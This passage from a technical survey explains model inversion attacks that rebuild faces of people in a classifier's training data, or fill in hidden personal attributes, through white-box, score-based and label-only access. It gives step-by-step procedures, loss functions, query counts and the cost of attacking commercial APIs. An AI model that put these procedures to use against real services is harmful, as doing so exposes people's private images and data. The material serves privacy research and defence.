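The two parts of the loss are

$$L_{\text{prior}}(z) = -D(G(z)), \qquad L_{\text{id}}(z) = -\log C(G(z))$$

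where $C$ is the target model's confidence in the chosen name. The realism loss, $L_{\text{prior}}$, is needed because a search can wander to unusual codes from which the generator draws distorted faces. The identity loss, $L_{\text{id}}$, falls as the target becomes more confident. If the confidence in "Ana" rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the identity loss drops from 4.6 to 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues compared GMI with the 2015 gradient attack and with a generator that had no help from the target model. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation model assigns to the right person:

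| Target network | 2015 gradient attack | Generator without the target | GMI | GMI, right name in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The paper's main reported improvement, "about 75%", is on the top-five measure, where the gradient attack scored 1% against face.evoLVe. Using the generator without the target model is the image equivalent of an imputation baseline. This scored zero, so the correct identifications depended on the target model.

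Comparing the attack with a baseline matters more if the attacker already has a damaged photograph of the person. When a mask hid the centre of the face, GMI reached 82% against face.evoLVe, while the baseline, which filled in the gap without using the target model, reached 34%. With a blurred photograph, GMI reached 51% and the baseline reached 6%.

### Tailoring the generator to the target

GMI's generator learns mostly about faces in general. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2021) introduced KED-MI, an attack that gives the target model a much larger role in training the GAN. KED-MI submits every public photograph to the target and records the confidence scores. A stranger's photograph might score 0.6 for "Ana" and 0.3 for "Ben". The discriminator is trained both to spot fakes and to predict these scores, which pushes the generator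 to preserve the features that the target uses to tell people apart.

KED-MI also looks for a range of codes for each person instead of a single one. It adjusts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, then draws codes $z = \sigma\epsilon + \mu$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. These codes produce faces with different poses and expressions.

On the same three network designs, KED-MI reached 72–81% accuracy, compared with 21–32% for GMI. GMI's scores were lower than in the original study, probably in part because Chen and colleagues averaged over five reconstructions instead of keeping the best. Against VGG16, training with the target's scores raised accuracy from 21% to 35%, and searching for a range of codes raised it to 47%. Using both, along with a term that favours confident predictions, raised it to 72%. An attacker with several models trained on the same people can attack them together,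 which raised accuracy to 95% when all three networks were used.

*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended earlier attacks with a method called PLG-MI. For each name, the attacker picks the 30 public photographs with the highest scores and labels them with that name, although they show other people. For a young white man with blond hair, the selected photographs mostly showed white people with blond hair. The attacker then trains a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a name as well as a code. To reconstruct Ana's face, the attacker searches only among the faces that the generator produces for "Ana".

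PLG-MI also replaces the identity loss, because its gradient fades as the attack succeeds. Write $l_c$ for the target model's raw score for the chosen person, before the softmax function turns it into a confidence $p_c$. The gradient of $-\log p_c$ with respect to $l_c$ is $p_c - 1$. At a confidence of 0.99 it is only −0.01, so the search almost stops, even if the face could still improve. PLG-MI uses the max-margin loss:

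$$L_{\text{MM}} = -l_c + \max_{j\neq c} l_j$$

PLG-MI uses a max-margin loss, whose gradient is always −1 for the chosen person's raw score and +1 for the closest rival's, however confident the model is. In tests on CelebA, PLG-MI reached an attack accuracy of 97–100%, compared with 63–74% for KED-MI.

### Reusing a ready-made generator

Training a new GAN for every target takes time. Plug and Play Attacks (PPA), which Struppek and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid this by using StyleGAN2, a ready-made generator of high-resolution images. The same generator can be used against many targets because its training doesn't involve any of them. Torp and colleagues describe three stages in the attack: sampling codes, optimising them, and selecting the most robust results.

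This convenience can reduce accuracy. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, found that PPA reached only 20–23% accuracy on 64-by-64-pixel images, while their own tailored attack reached 78–95%. At 224 by 224 pixels the gap was smaller, with PPA at 77% and their attack at 91%.

Another attack from 2024, IF-GMI, adjusts both the latent code and the numbers that pass between the generator's layers. This gives the search more freedom. Torp and colleagues call IF-GMI the new state of the art for high-resolution images.

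Better tuning has since made PPA much stronger. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the generator and the target models but changed the search, making its initial steps ten times larger and replacing the loss. The version that performed best in most tests uses a target confidence of about 1.05 for the chosen person. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gradient never fades to zero.

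These changes raised the attack's accuracy from 82.3% to 96.9% against a ResNet-152 network trained on FaceScrub, a data set of 530 celebrities, and from 45.9% to 69.5% on CelebA. Measured with another face-recognition network, the FaceScrub reconstructions were also about 12% closer to the real photographs, so the attack did more than exploit quirks of the evaluation model. The original attack scored lower partly because it was poorly tuned, so tests that use it understate what a determined attacker could do.

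All these attacks need usable gradients, which white-box access doesn't guarantee. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that PLG-MI could not get an effective gradient from palmprint classifiers that compute with 8-bit integers.

### Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can create a new picture by starting from pure noise. Li and colleagues describe their attack, Diff-MI, as the first to use a diffusion model for white-box inversion. The attacker labels public photographs in the same way as in PLG-MI, trains a diffusion model on them, and then fine-tunes a few of its layers so that the target model assigns the generated pictures to the right names.

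To reconstruct a face, Diff-MI starts from a picture of random noise and adjusts it to lower two losses. One measures whether the target recognises the chosen person. The other measures realism:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = E\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the current picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the diffusion model's estimate of that noise given the person $y$. The estimate is usually accurate if the underlying picture resembles the model's training data, so a small error suggests that the face is realistic.

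On CelebA, Diff-MI was slightly less accurate than PLG-MI, at 93–97%, but its images were more realistic, with an FID about 20% lower on average. Human raters who compared pairs of images found Diff-MI's more realistic 86% of the time and more similar to the real person 73% of the time. Diff-MI also did better than PLG-MI on chest X-rays, at 64% against 37%, although the classes there are diseases rather than people. Its main drawback is that it requires training a diffusion model for each target.

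The similarly named *DiffMI* (2025) avoids that cost by using a diffusion model trained only on faces in general. It attacks systems that compare embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a face, instead of classifiers that return names. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) sets out its steps:

1. Draw 1,000 random latent codes, turn them into faces, and keep the roughly 10% that pass strict quality checks.
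2. Find the three faces whose embeddings are most similar to the victim's.
3. Adjust their codes, within a fixed limit, to make the embeddings more similar still.
4. Stop after 100 rounds, or earlier if the similarity reaches 0.99.

Because the attacker starts with the embedding of a particular face, this is closer to query-input reconstruction than to class reconstruction.

### Why the auxiliary data matter

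In the standard CelebA test, the attacker's photographs show people who are not in the target's training data, but both sets come from the same collection. They share a style and cropping, and both show celebrities. A real attacker might have to use photographs from a different source.

Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2023 and Li and colleagues in 2024. Both used a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, and replaced the attacker's photographs with FFHQ, a varied collection of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, or with FaceScrub:

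| Attack | Other people in CelebA | FFHQ | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, 2023 tests | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| KED-MI, 2023 tests | 63% | 34% | 5% |
| PLG-MI, 2023 tests | 97% | 89% | 55% |
| PLG-MI, 2024 tests | 97% | 87% | 83% |
| Diff-MI, 2024 tests | 93% | 78% | 75% |

Every attack did worse with photographs from elsewhere, but the newer ones lost a smaller share of their accuracy. FaceScrub was the hardest source, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because many of its pictures are poorly lit or show only part of a face. PLG-MI's accuracy with FaceScrub differs by 28 percentage points between the two studies. Li and colleagues used a cleaned and aligned version of the data, which may explain much of the gap.

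Preparation can matter more than quantity. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in the public data from 1,000 to 100, GMI's accuracy against VGG16 fell only from 78% to 72%. Switching to PubFig83, a collection with more sunglasses, reduced it to 48%. Rotating the faces so that the eyes were level and cropping out the background brought it back to 67%. (These tests apparently gave the attacker photographs with the centre of the face masked, since the starting accuracy matches that experiment.)

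If the public data lack the necessary features, the attack may produce only the closest image the generator can make. Chen and colleagues trained a target on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only the digits 5 to 9. GMI's reconstructions of a "0" tended to look like a "6". The target classified them as "0" because it could only assign labels from 0 to 4. An evaluation model trained on all ten digits recognized just 8% of GMI's reconstructions as the intended digit. The figure for KED-MI was 68%, so using the target to train the GAN can partly make up for unsuitable data.

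### How researchers measure attack accuracy

Researchers calculate attack accuracy with a separate evaluation model, trained on the same people as the target model but usually with a different network design. This model is meant to catch pictures that score highly on the target model but contain nothing recognisable.

Evaluation models are very accurate on real photographs. Those that Peng and colleagues used for high-resolution attacks scored 96.5% on FaceScrub and 94.9% on CelebA. This accuracy may not carry over to reconstructions, because the attacker has optimised them to produce a high score from a similar network.

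The evaluation model's task is also easier than recognising someone, because it must match every image to one of the people it was trained on and has no "none of these" option. A face could look more like Ana than like any of the other 529 people in FaceScrub, even if a friend of Ana's wouldn't recognise her from it.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Diff-MI raised its attack accuracy from 76% to 93%, but human raters chose the pictures made without fine-tuning as more realistic 67% of the time and as more similar to the real person 53% of the time. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) concludes that no single measure can establish that an inversion succeeded, and recommends reporting several.

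### Do the reconstructions show the right person?

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the standard evaluation greatly overstates how much these attacks reveal. They re-examined 27 combinations of attack, target model and data, including some with defences. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

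They first checked Gemini on real FaceScrub photographs. It answered "yes" for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching ones. Its verdicts on reconstructions were often much less favourable than the standard evaluation. The FaceScrub targets below are ResNet-18 networks and the CelebA targets are VGG16 networks:

| Attack | Target's training data | Attacker's data | Standard attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini |
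|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

MetFaces consists of faces from works of art, so it is unsuitable auxiliary data. When IF-GMI used it, the attack still scored 72.5% on attack accuracy, the standard measure, but Gemini recognised the right person in fewer than one in 60 pictures. Attack accuracy can therefore be high even when poor auxiliary data makes an attack fail almost completely.

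The paper reports false-positive rates of up to 99%, meaning that the evaluation model accepted up to 99% of the pictures that Gemini rejected. The share of successes that were false can be lower. For PPA, the false-positive rate was 90%, but about 71% of the pictures counted as successes failed Gemini's test.

Ho and colleagues attribute these errors to adversarial features, the kind of pattern that also makes plain gradient search fail. Such patterns often fool other networks trained for the same task. To test this explanation, the researchers compared PPA reconstructions that didn't match the intended person with real photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name. The evaluation model assigned 89% of the reconstructions to the intended name, but only 0.9% of the photographs to the name they were paired with.

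This comparison doesn't fully isolate adversarial features. A reconstruction may share someone's hair, skin tone and face shape without being a convincing likeness, while a random stranger usually shares much less. Photographs of lookalikes would have made a fairer comparison.

Gemini also misjudges some reconstructions. Four people each assessed 300 reconstructions from ten of the set-ups, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the pictures the human judges considered a match, but also 23% of those they rejected. In another comparison in the paper, Gemini's false-positive rate was 15% and the standard evaluation model's was 44%. Human judgement therefore supports using Gemini over the standard method.

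However, 44% is far below the 90% that Gemini's verdicts imply for PPA. If the evaluation model had accepted only 44% of PPA's non-matching pictures, at least 85% of all the pictures would have had to be real matches for the attack accuracy to reach 91%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the human sample mixed several attacks and left out disputed pictures. There is strong evidence that the standard measure is inflated, but the size of the error for any one attack is less certain.

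Smith and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that standard tests understate leakage. Their paper doesn't respond to Ho and colleagues, and the two criticisms are compatible: researchers may use attacks that are too weak and also count too many of the results as successes. Smith and colleagues also scored the same reconstructions with a second evaluation model, trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs. Both studies include PPA attacks on undefended ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub:

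| Judge | Reconstructions accepted |
|---|---|
| Standard evaluation model, Ho and colleagues | 87% |
| Standard evaluation model, Smith and colleagues | 82% |
| Adversarially trained evaluation model, Smith and colleagues | 46% |
| Gemini, Ho and colleagues | 30% |

The two teams trained their own networks and produced different pictures, but in both cases changing the evaluation model removed much of the apparent success. Changing it can also increase the apparent success. When the target had undergone strong adversarial training, the standard evaluation model accepted 43% of the reconstructions and the adversarially trained one accepted 90%. Smith and colleagues don't treat either model's results as definitive. Their adversarially trained model may favour pictures from targets that rely on the same kinds of features, so its higher score doesn't prove that people would recognise the faces.

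## Do GAN-based attacks work through an API that returns only scores or labels?

GAN-based attacks can work through an API, but the attacker has to replace the missing gradients with queries. Estimating the gradient from scores, as in the 2015 black-box attack on faces, takes two queries for each number in the latent code. For a code of 512 numbers, that is 1,024 queries per step, or about 1.5 million for the 1,500 steps of one GMI attempt. This method fails if the API returns only labels, because a tiny change to the code almost never changes the label.

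### Training a surrogate and a generator together

Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, train a surrogate model and a generator at the same time. Their attacker sees confidence scores but has no photographs and knows nothing about the target's design. The attacker repeats four steps until the query budget runs out:

1. Use the generator to turn random noise into a batch of pictures.
2. Submit these pictures to the target, along with a batch of pure noise.
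3. Train the surrogate on the target's answers.
4. Hold the surrogate fixed and use its gradients to adjust the generator, so that the surrogate assigns the generated pictures to the chosen class.

The surrogate's loss is its error on the noise minus a fraction of its error on the generated images. This setup, borrowed from GANs, keeps either network from becoming much stronger than the other.

Against models that classify handwritten digits, the attack produced recognisable digits for up to 60% of the labels. Individual images from the generator did not converge on one training image, but their average was close to the class average, so the researchers averaged about 1,000 of them. The attack trains its generator without any real images, which makes faces much harder to reconstruct. Later attacks therefore start with a generator trained on public photographs, as white-box attacks do.

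### Searching latent codes with confidence scores

The black-box version of MIRROR, a 2022 attack, searches with a genetic algorithm. It tests a set of latent codes, keeps those with the highest scores, combines and randomly alters them, and tests the results. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 100,000 queries to find starting points, which the attacker can reuse for every person, and another 20,000 for each person.

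A genetic algorithm learns nothing general about which codes work. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, instead train an agent, a network that learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Their attack, RLB-MI, trains a new agent for each person:

1. Draw a random latent code $s$ and let the agent propose a second code $a$.
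2. Blend the two into $s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)a$.
3. Generate a picture from $a$ and another from $s'$, and submit both to the target.
4. Compute the reward, update the agent, and start again with a new random code.

If $p(\cdot)$ is the target's confidence in the chosen person and $q(\cdot)$ is its highest confidence in anyone else, the reward is

$$R = 2\ln p(s') + 2\ln p(a) + 8\ln\left(p(s') - q(s')\right)$$

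The last term has the largest weight, so the agent learns to look for features that set the person apart. If the difference is zero or negative, a tiny positive number replaces it. If both pictures score 0.6 for "Ana" and 0.3 for the closest rival, the reward is −11.7. If the scores improve to 0.9 and 0.05, the reward rises to −1.7.

The setting $\alpha$ controls how varied the faces are. At 0.97, the attack keeps most of the random code, so it produces a range of faces but is less accurate. The main experiments use an $\alpha$ of 0 and 40,000 rounds. Li and colleagues put the total at 80,000 queries per person, which matches two queries per round. But when $\alpha$ is 0, $s'$ and $a$ are the same code and produce the same picture, so the attacker could send that picture once per round and halve the number of queries.

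Training the agent for longer can make the attack less accurate. Against a model of 50 people, the attack's accuracy peaked at about 25,000 rounds and then fell, because the agent had begun to exploit quirks of the target model.

Newer attacks change the learning method. *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses several agents to find a range of suitable latent codes and reports results comparable to the best black-box attacks. KED-MI also finds a range of codes, but with white-box access. *PPO-MI* (2025) trains an agent to modify a latent code step by step, using the target's scores as feedback.

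### Finding a direction from labels alone

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, developed BREP-MI for APIs that return only a label. They assume that the most typical pictures of Ana lie far from the point at which the target would start calling them someone else. The attack therefore looks for the latent code with the most room around it:

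1. Generate random faces until the target labels one "Ana".
2. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius $R$ around its latent code, generate a face from each, and query the labels.
3. If all 32 are "Ana", make the sphere 30% larger and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, move the code away from the points that failed. If the new code no longer gives "Ana", undo the move and try other points.
5. Stop when 1,000 rounds at the same radius have not produced a sphere that is entirely "Ana".

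Write $u_n$ for the direction of point $n$, and let $\Phi_n$ be 0 if the target labels that point "Ana" and −1 if it doesn't. With $N$ points, the direction of the move is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_n u_n$$

For example, a code of two numbers might have four test points at a radius of 2, one each to the right, left, top and bottom. If only the point on the right fails, $\hat{g}$ is (−0.25, 0). The step size is a third of the radius, so the code moves 0.17 to the left. Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear model this direction approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. For a network with hidden layers, the estimate becomes less reliable once the sphere is too large.

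Their experiment on 300 celebrities shows both effects. When the attack first found a sphere of radius 2 in which the API labelled every face as the right person, a separate evaluation model recognised 23% of the faces. It recognised 80% at a radius of 12.6, which 71% of the searches reached, and 70% at the next radius. The attacker has no evaluation model, so can't tell where to stop, but the stopping rule still gave 76% overall.

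Han and colleagues object that the first step has no limit on how many random faces the attacker may need before the target model labels one "Ana". Li and colleagues submitted 20,000 generated faces to a model that recognises 8,631 people, and 66% of those people had no matching face. BREP-MI couldn't begin an attack on them. Doubling the number of faces barely reduced this share, because most of the new faces matched people who already had many.

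### Moving the target's decisions into a surrogate

The attacker can also use labels to build a surrogate and then attack it with full access. The obvious way is to label public photographs by querying the target and train the surrogate on them. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, tried this and reached an attack accuracy of only 6%, because some names matched very few photographs. Their own attack, LOKT, generates the missing examples:

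1. Train a generator that takes a name and a random code and draws a face.
2. Ask the target to label each generated face.
3. Train a discriminator to tell generated faces from public photographs and to predict the target's labels.
4. Use the discriminator's gradients to teach the generator to draw faces that match the requested names, and repeat.
5. Generate 500 faces per name, label them with the target, and train three more surrogates on them.
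6. Run a white-box attack, such as PLG-MI, on the surrogates.

Using the discriminator itself as a surrogate raised the accuracy of the same white-box attack, KED-MI, from 6% to 42%. Combining the three extra surrogates with PLG-MI raised accuracy to 94%.

A surrogate trained on labels can guide a search for high confidence scores. In the tests, faces that a surrogate was sure about usually scored highly on the target too. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to networks learning the clearest patterns first. The surrogate therefore becomes confident about typical pictures of Ana long before it learns the doubtful ones, and the target is also most confident about the typical pictures.

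### Labelling photographs for a diffusion model

Two other label-only attacks train a model to produce the face directly. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the missing confidence scores from the target's error rate and the typical distance between a record and the decision boundary. It then trains an inversion network on these estimates, as Yang and colleagues did with real scores.

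Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unstoppable Attack*, use a diffusion model. The attacker labels public photographs with the target and trains the diffusion model on the photographs and their labels. In one training example out of ten, the label is left out, so the model also learns to work without it. To draw Ana, the attacker combines the noise estimates made with and without the label at each step:

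$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon_{\text{Ana}} - \omega\,\epsilon_{\text{no label}}$$

A larger $\omega$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes "Ana" from faces in general, but makes the images less realistic. The researchers set it to 4. They then randomly crop and flip each image, submit the altered versions to the target, and keep the images whose altered versions the target most often still labels "Ana".

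This attack needs no search and mainly requires one query per photograph. In the test without shared identities, this took about 196,000 queries for a model covering 530 people, or roughly 370 per person, plus the queries for the final selection. The paper reports more accurate and realistic faces than those from earlier generators.

But the diffusion model learns what "Ana" looks like from pictures of strangers that the target model labels as Ana, so the result depends on how well the target recognises the real Ana. For one person whom the target never recognised in test photographs, it gave the right label to only 38% of the altered versions of even the best generated picture.

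### How much does the attacker lose without the model?

Two studies tested several of these attacks on the same type of network, face.evoLVe, trained on 1,000 people from CelebA. The attacker had photographs of other people from the same collection:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Accuracy, Han and colleagues | Accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | The model | Not needed | 25% | 26% |
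| KED-MI | The model | Not needed | 74% | 81% |
| PLG-MI | The model | Not needed | – | 99% |
| MIRROR | Scores | 100,000, plus 20,000 per person | 53% | – |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 80,000 per person | 79% | – |
| BREP-MI | Labels | about 60,000 per person | 72% | 74% |
| LOKT | Labels | 12.7 million for all 1,000 people | – | 94% |

The figures for MIRROR and RLB-MI are the standard budgets that Li and colleagues list. For BREP-MI, Kahla and colleagues give a much lower figure of 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. Nguyen and colleagues counted 18 million queries in total, or 60,000 per person if that total covers the 300 people they attacked. The stopping rule could explain most of the gap, since the last 1,000 unsuccessful rounds alone take at least 32,000 queries.

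LOKT used 30% fewer queries than BREP-MI in this comparison, and this advantage grows with the number of victims because the same surrogates cover all 1,000 people. Attacking all of them takes about 12,700 queries per person. For a single victim, LOKT would need by far the most queries of any attack in the table.

RLB-MI scored higher than KED-MI in Han and colleagues' test, although KED-MI uses the model's gradients. An attacker who has the model could also run RLB-MI on it, so having the model is not a disadvantage. PLG-MI also uses the gradients and scored 99%, which confirms that KED-MI used them poorly.

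The gap between LOKT and PLG-MI is five percentage points, but it widens when the attacker's photographs come from a different dataset. With portraits from FFHQ, LOKT fell to 62% while PLG-MI stayed at 95%. In Han and colleagues' tests, switching to FFHQ reduced RLB-MI from 79% to 43% and BREP-MI from 72% to 41%. White-box access therefore helps most when the attacker lacks suitable auxiliary data.

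These percentages also share the weaknesses of attack accuracy. Li and colleagues found that the evaluation model still classified some badly distorted RLB-MI pictures as the target with high confidence. They attribute this to the long search, which can drift towards adversarial patterns.

Query attacks also work on palmprint and iris classifiers. In 2026 tests reported in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, RLB-MI recovered 54% of identities from a palmprint classifier. BREP-MI recovered 63% from an iris classifier compressed to about 4.5 bits per number. A recovery counted only if both the target and a separate evaluation model recognised the result. Low-precision arithmetic, which can defeat PLG-MI, therefore doesn't stop an attacker who relies on queries.

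### Cutting the number of queries

Most of these tests used small pictures and models that recognise between 50 and 1,000 people. Li and colleagues designed a black-box attack called SMILE for larger models and much smaller query budgets:

1. Submit 2,500 generated faces to the target and record the scores.
2. Take a face-recognition model that someone has published, and retrain its last two layers to reproduce those scores.
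3. Run a white-box attack on this surrogate to get a latent code for "Ana".
4. Improve the code with 1,000 more queries to the target, using a search method that needs no gradients.

Because the labels are uneven, the second step gives more weight to faces whose top name is rare. It also trains three versions of the final layers and rewards them for making different predictions. In one test, these changes raised the surrogate's accuracy on real photographs from 12% to 37%. The surrogate is still a poor copy, but it only has to provide a good starting point.

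The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network that recognises 8,631 people, with a generator trained on FFHQ:

| Attack | Access | Queries for one person | Queries for 50 people | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | White-box | Not needed | Not needed | 98% |
| MIRROR | Scores | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 45% |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 80,000 | 4 million | 63% |
| SMILE | Scores | 3,500 | 52,500 | 69–74% |

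SMILE's accuracy depends on the published model that the attacker starts from. With a generator trained on CelebA, SMILE scored 39–44%, about the same as RLB-MI's 43%. The percentages appear to be based on only 49 people, so small differences mean little. SMILE's saving in queries is much clearer than its gain in accuracy.

### Could the attacks work on a live service?

Li and colleagues put the price of commercial face-recognition APIs at $0.001 or more per call. The table applies that price, together with an invented limit of 60 queries a minute:

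| Attack | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE, one person | 3,500 | $3.50 | 1 hour |
| BREP-MI, one person | 60,000 | $60 | 17 hours |
| RLB-MI, one person | 80,000 | $80 | 22 hours |
| MIRROR, one person | 120,000 | $120 | 33 hours |
| Diffusion model, 530 people | at least 196,000 | $196 | 2 days |
| LOKT, 1,000 people | 12.7 million | $12,660 | 5 months |

Someone who wants one person's face could afford the queries. Query limits are a bigger obstacle to LOKT, although a client with a higher limit could finish much sooner. Kahla and colleagues note that Google's vision API caps queries per minute and that other services may ban clients who send unusually many. A service could also detect an attack from the pattern of queries, because a search for one person submits thousands of similar faces. SMILE sends far fewer similar faces, and the diffusion attack mostly sends ordinary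 photographs of different people.

SMILE trains its surrogate on the scores for every person the target can recognize, which would be 8,631 scores per query in the test above. An API that returns only the top few scores would give it much less information. All these attacks also need a classifier with a class for the victim. A service that only detects faces, or checks whether two photographs match, has no "Ana" class to reconstruct.

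None of the experiments in these tables targeted a live commercial service. Han and colleagues cite Amazon's Rekognition as a reason to study black-box attacks, but they trained their own target models. SMILE's tests were closer to real conditions because they used models that other people had trained and published, but the researchers downloaded those models and simulated the API. The results support the query counts and accuracy, but they do not show whether an attacker could get past a provider's rate limits and monitoring.

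## Which model family leaks most when the same data or attack is used?

Which model family leaks most depends on the attack and sometimes on the data. Only a few studies compare several families under the same conditions, and those that include tree-based models use tables of personal data rather than images.

### A tree and a network trained on the same people

Mehnaz and colleagues trained a decision tree and a neural network with three hidden layers on each of two data sets, using BigML's default settings, then ran the same black-box attacks on both types of model. The attacker again tried to infer whether people in the General Social Survey had watched X-rated films, and the marital status of people in the US census data.

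The table gives each attack's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 0 is random guessing. CSMIA uses confidence scores, and LOMIA uses only labels:

| Target model | Target's accuracy | 2015 attack | CSMIA | LOMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage survey, tree | 66.3% | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Marriage survey, network | 64.2% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Census, tree | 86.1% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
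| Census, network | 85.0% | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the marriage survey, the tree leaked about twice as much as the network to CSMIA, but slightly less to LOMIA. Neither attack did much better than chance against the network. Both had a G-mean of about 51.5%, and random guessing can reach 50%.

The network had learned little, so it had little to leak. It was slightly less accurate than always answering "very happy", which would have been right for 64.4% of the respondents.

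The network's confidence scores also moved in the same direction for nearly everyone. For 9,210 people, the network returned the true label whichever answer the attacker filled in, and CSMIA guessed "no" for 97% of them. For another 5,014, it never returned the true label, and CSMIA guessed "yes" for 94%. This is what we would expect if filling in "yes" makes the network slightly less confident about almost everybody. The guess then depends mainly on whether the network was right about the person's marriage, which is only weakly related to their answer about films. In the first group, 18% had answered "yes", compared with 22% in the second.

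CSMIA distinguished between individuals better when it attacked the tree than when it attacked the network. Among the 4,305 people the tree mislabelled whichever answer was entered, CSMIA guessed "yes" for 1,876, and 33% of those guesses were correct, while 23% of the whole group had answered "yes". The tree also produced more than twice as many clear cases as the network, and 65% of them were correct, compared with 56% of the network's.

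On the census data, the two models leaked equally, but this is little evidence about either family because LOMIA again relied on the link between income and marriage. Its results against the network are exactly what an attacker would get by guessing that everyone who earns more than $50,000 is married and everyone else is single. An attacker who already knows that high earners are usually married could make the same guesses without querying any model.

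Changing the data affected leakage far more than changing the model family did. Mehnaz and colleagues suggest that the balance of answers played a part, since 20% of the survey respondents had answered "yes" to watching X-rated films, while 48% of the people in the census data were married. The difference was not due to the trees relying much more heavily on one of these hidden attributes, as BigML's measure of importance was 7.3% for watching X-rated films and 9.6% for marital status.

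They also tried to compare the families on the steak survey. The network correctly predicted how only 34% of the respondents liked their steak cooked, fewer than the 39% it would have got by always answering "medium rare", so the researchers dropped it. The tree was right for 96% of the 331 people it was trained on, a sign that it had memorised many of them. Using this tree, CSMIA put 47% of the respondents in the correct age group out of four, compared with 28% for always guessing the most common group. LOMIA was right in 72 of the 75 clear cases. This is a large leak, but it may reflect how closely the tree fitted a small data set rather than a general weakness of trees. A network trained to fit the same people as closely might leak too.

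### Learning to fill in the missing features

Mehnaz and colleagues tested two families. In their study of companies that make predictions jointly, Luo and colleagues covered four types of model: logistic regression, single trees, random forests and neural networks. The attacker is again a company that has the model and wants the features its partner holds.

Equation solving works for logistic regression and path restriction works for single trees, but neither suits a forest or a network. For these, Luo and colleagues designed the generative regression network, a second neural network that learns to produce the missing features:

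1. Collect the known features and confidence scores of many applicants.
2. Feed one applicant's known features into the generator, along with some random numbers. The generator outputs a guess for each hidden feature.
3. Submit the known and guessed features to the target model together.
4. Compare the resulting scores with the applicant's real scores, and use the gradient of the difference to adjust the generator.
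5. Repeat for all the applicants many times, then use the generator's final guesses.

Suppose an applicant is 25, has an income of 2,000 and received a score of 0.7. The generator estimates deposits of 2,000 and two online purchases, but the target model returns 0.5 for that combination. The squared difference is 0.04, and the attacker adjusts the generator to reduce it.

Over $n$ applicants, the attacker looks for the generator $G$ that minimises

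$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell\Big(f\big(x^t,\,G(x^t,r^t)\big),\,v^t\Big)+\Omega(G)$$

Here $x^t$ holds the known features of applicant $t$, $r^t$ the random numbers and $v^t$ the real scores. The function $f$ is the target model, $\ell$ measures the difference between two sets of scores, and $\Omega$ penalises guesses that vary too widely.

Unlike a GAN, this attack has no discriminator and needs no real examples of the hidden features. It works because the same generator is used for every applicant. Many combinations of deposits and purchases would explain a single score of 0.7, but to fit thousands of scores at once, the generator has to learn a pattern that links the known features to the hidden ones.

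The researchers tested each part of the attack on a logistic regression trained on bank marketing data, with 40% of the features hidden. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1:

| Version of the attack | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.122 |
| Without the penalty on widely varying guesses | 0.147 |
| Without the random numbers | 0.151 |
| Without the known features as input to the generator | 0.171 |
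| Random guessing | 0.246 |
| Without the generator, using only the target model and its scores | 0.286 |

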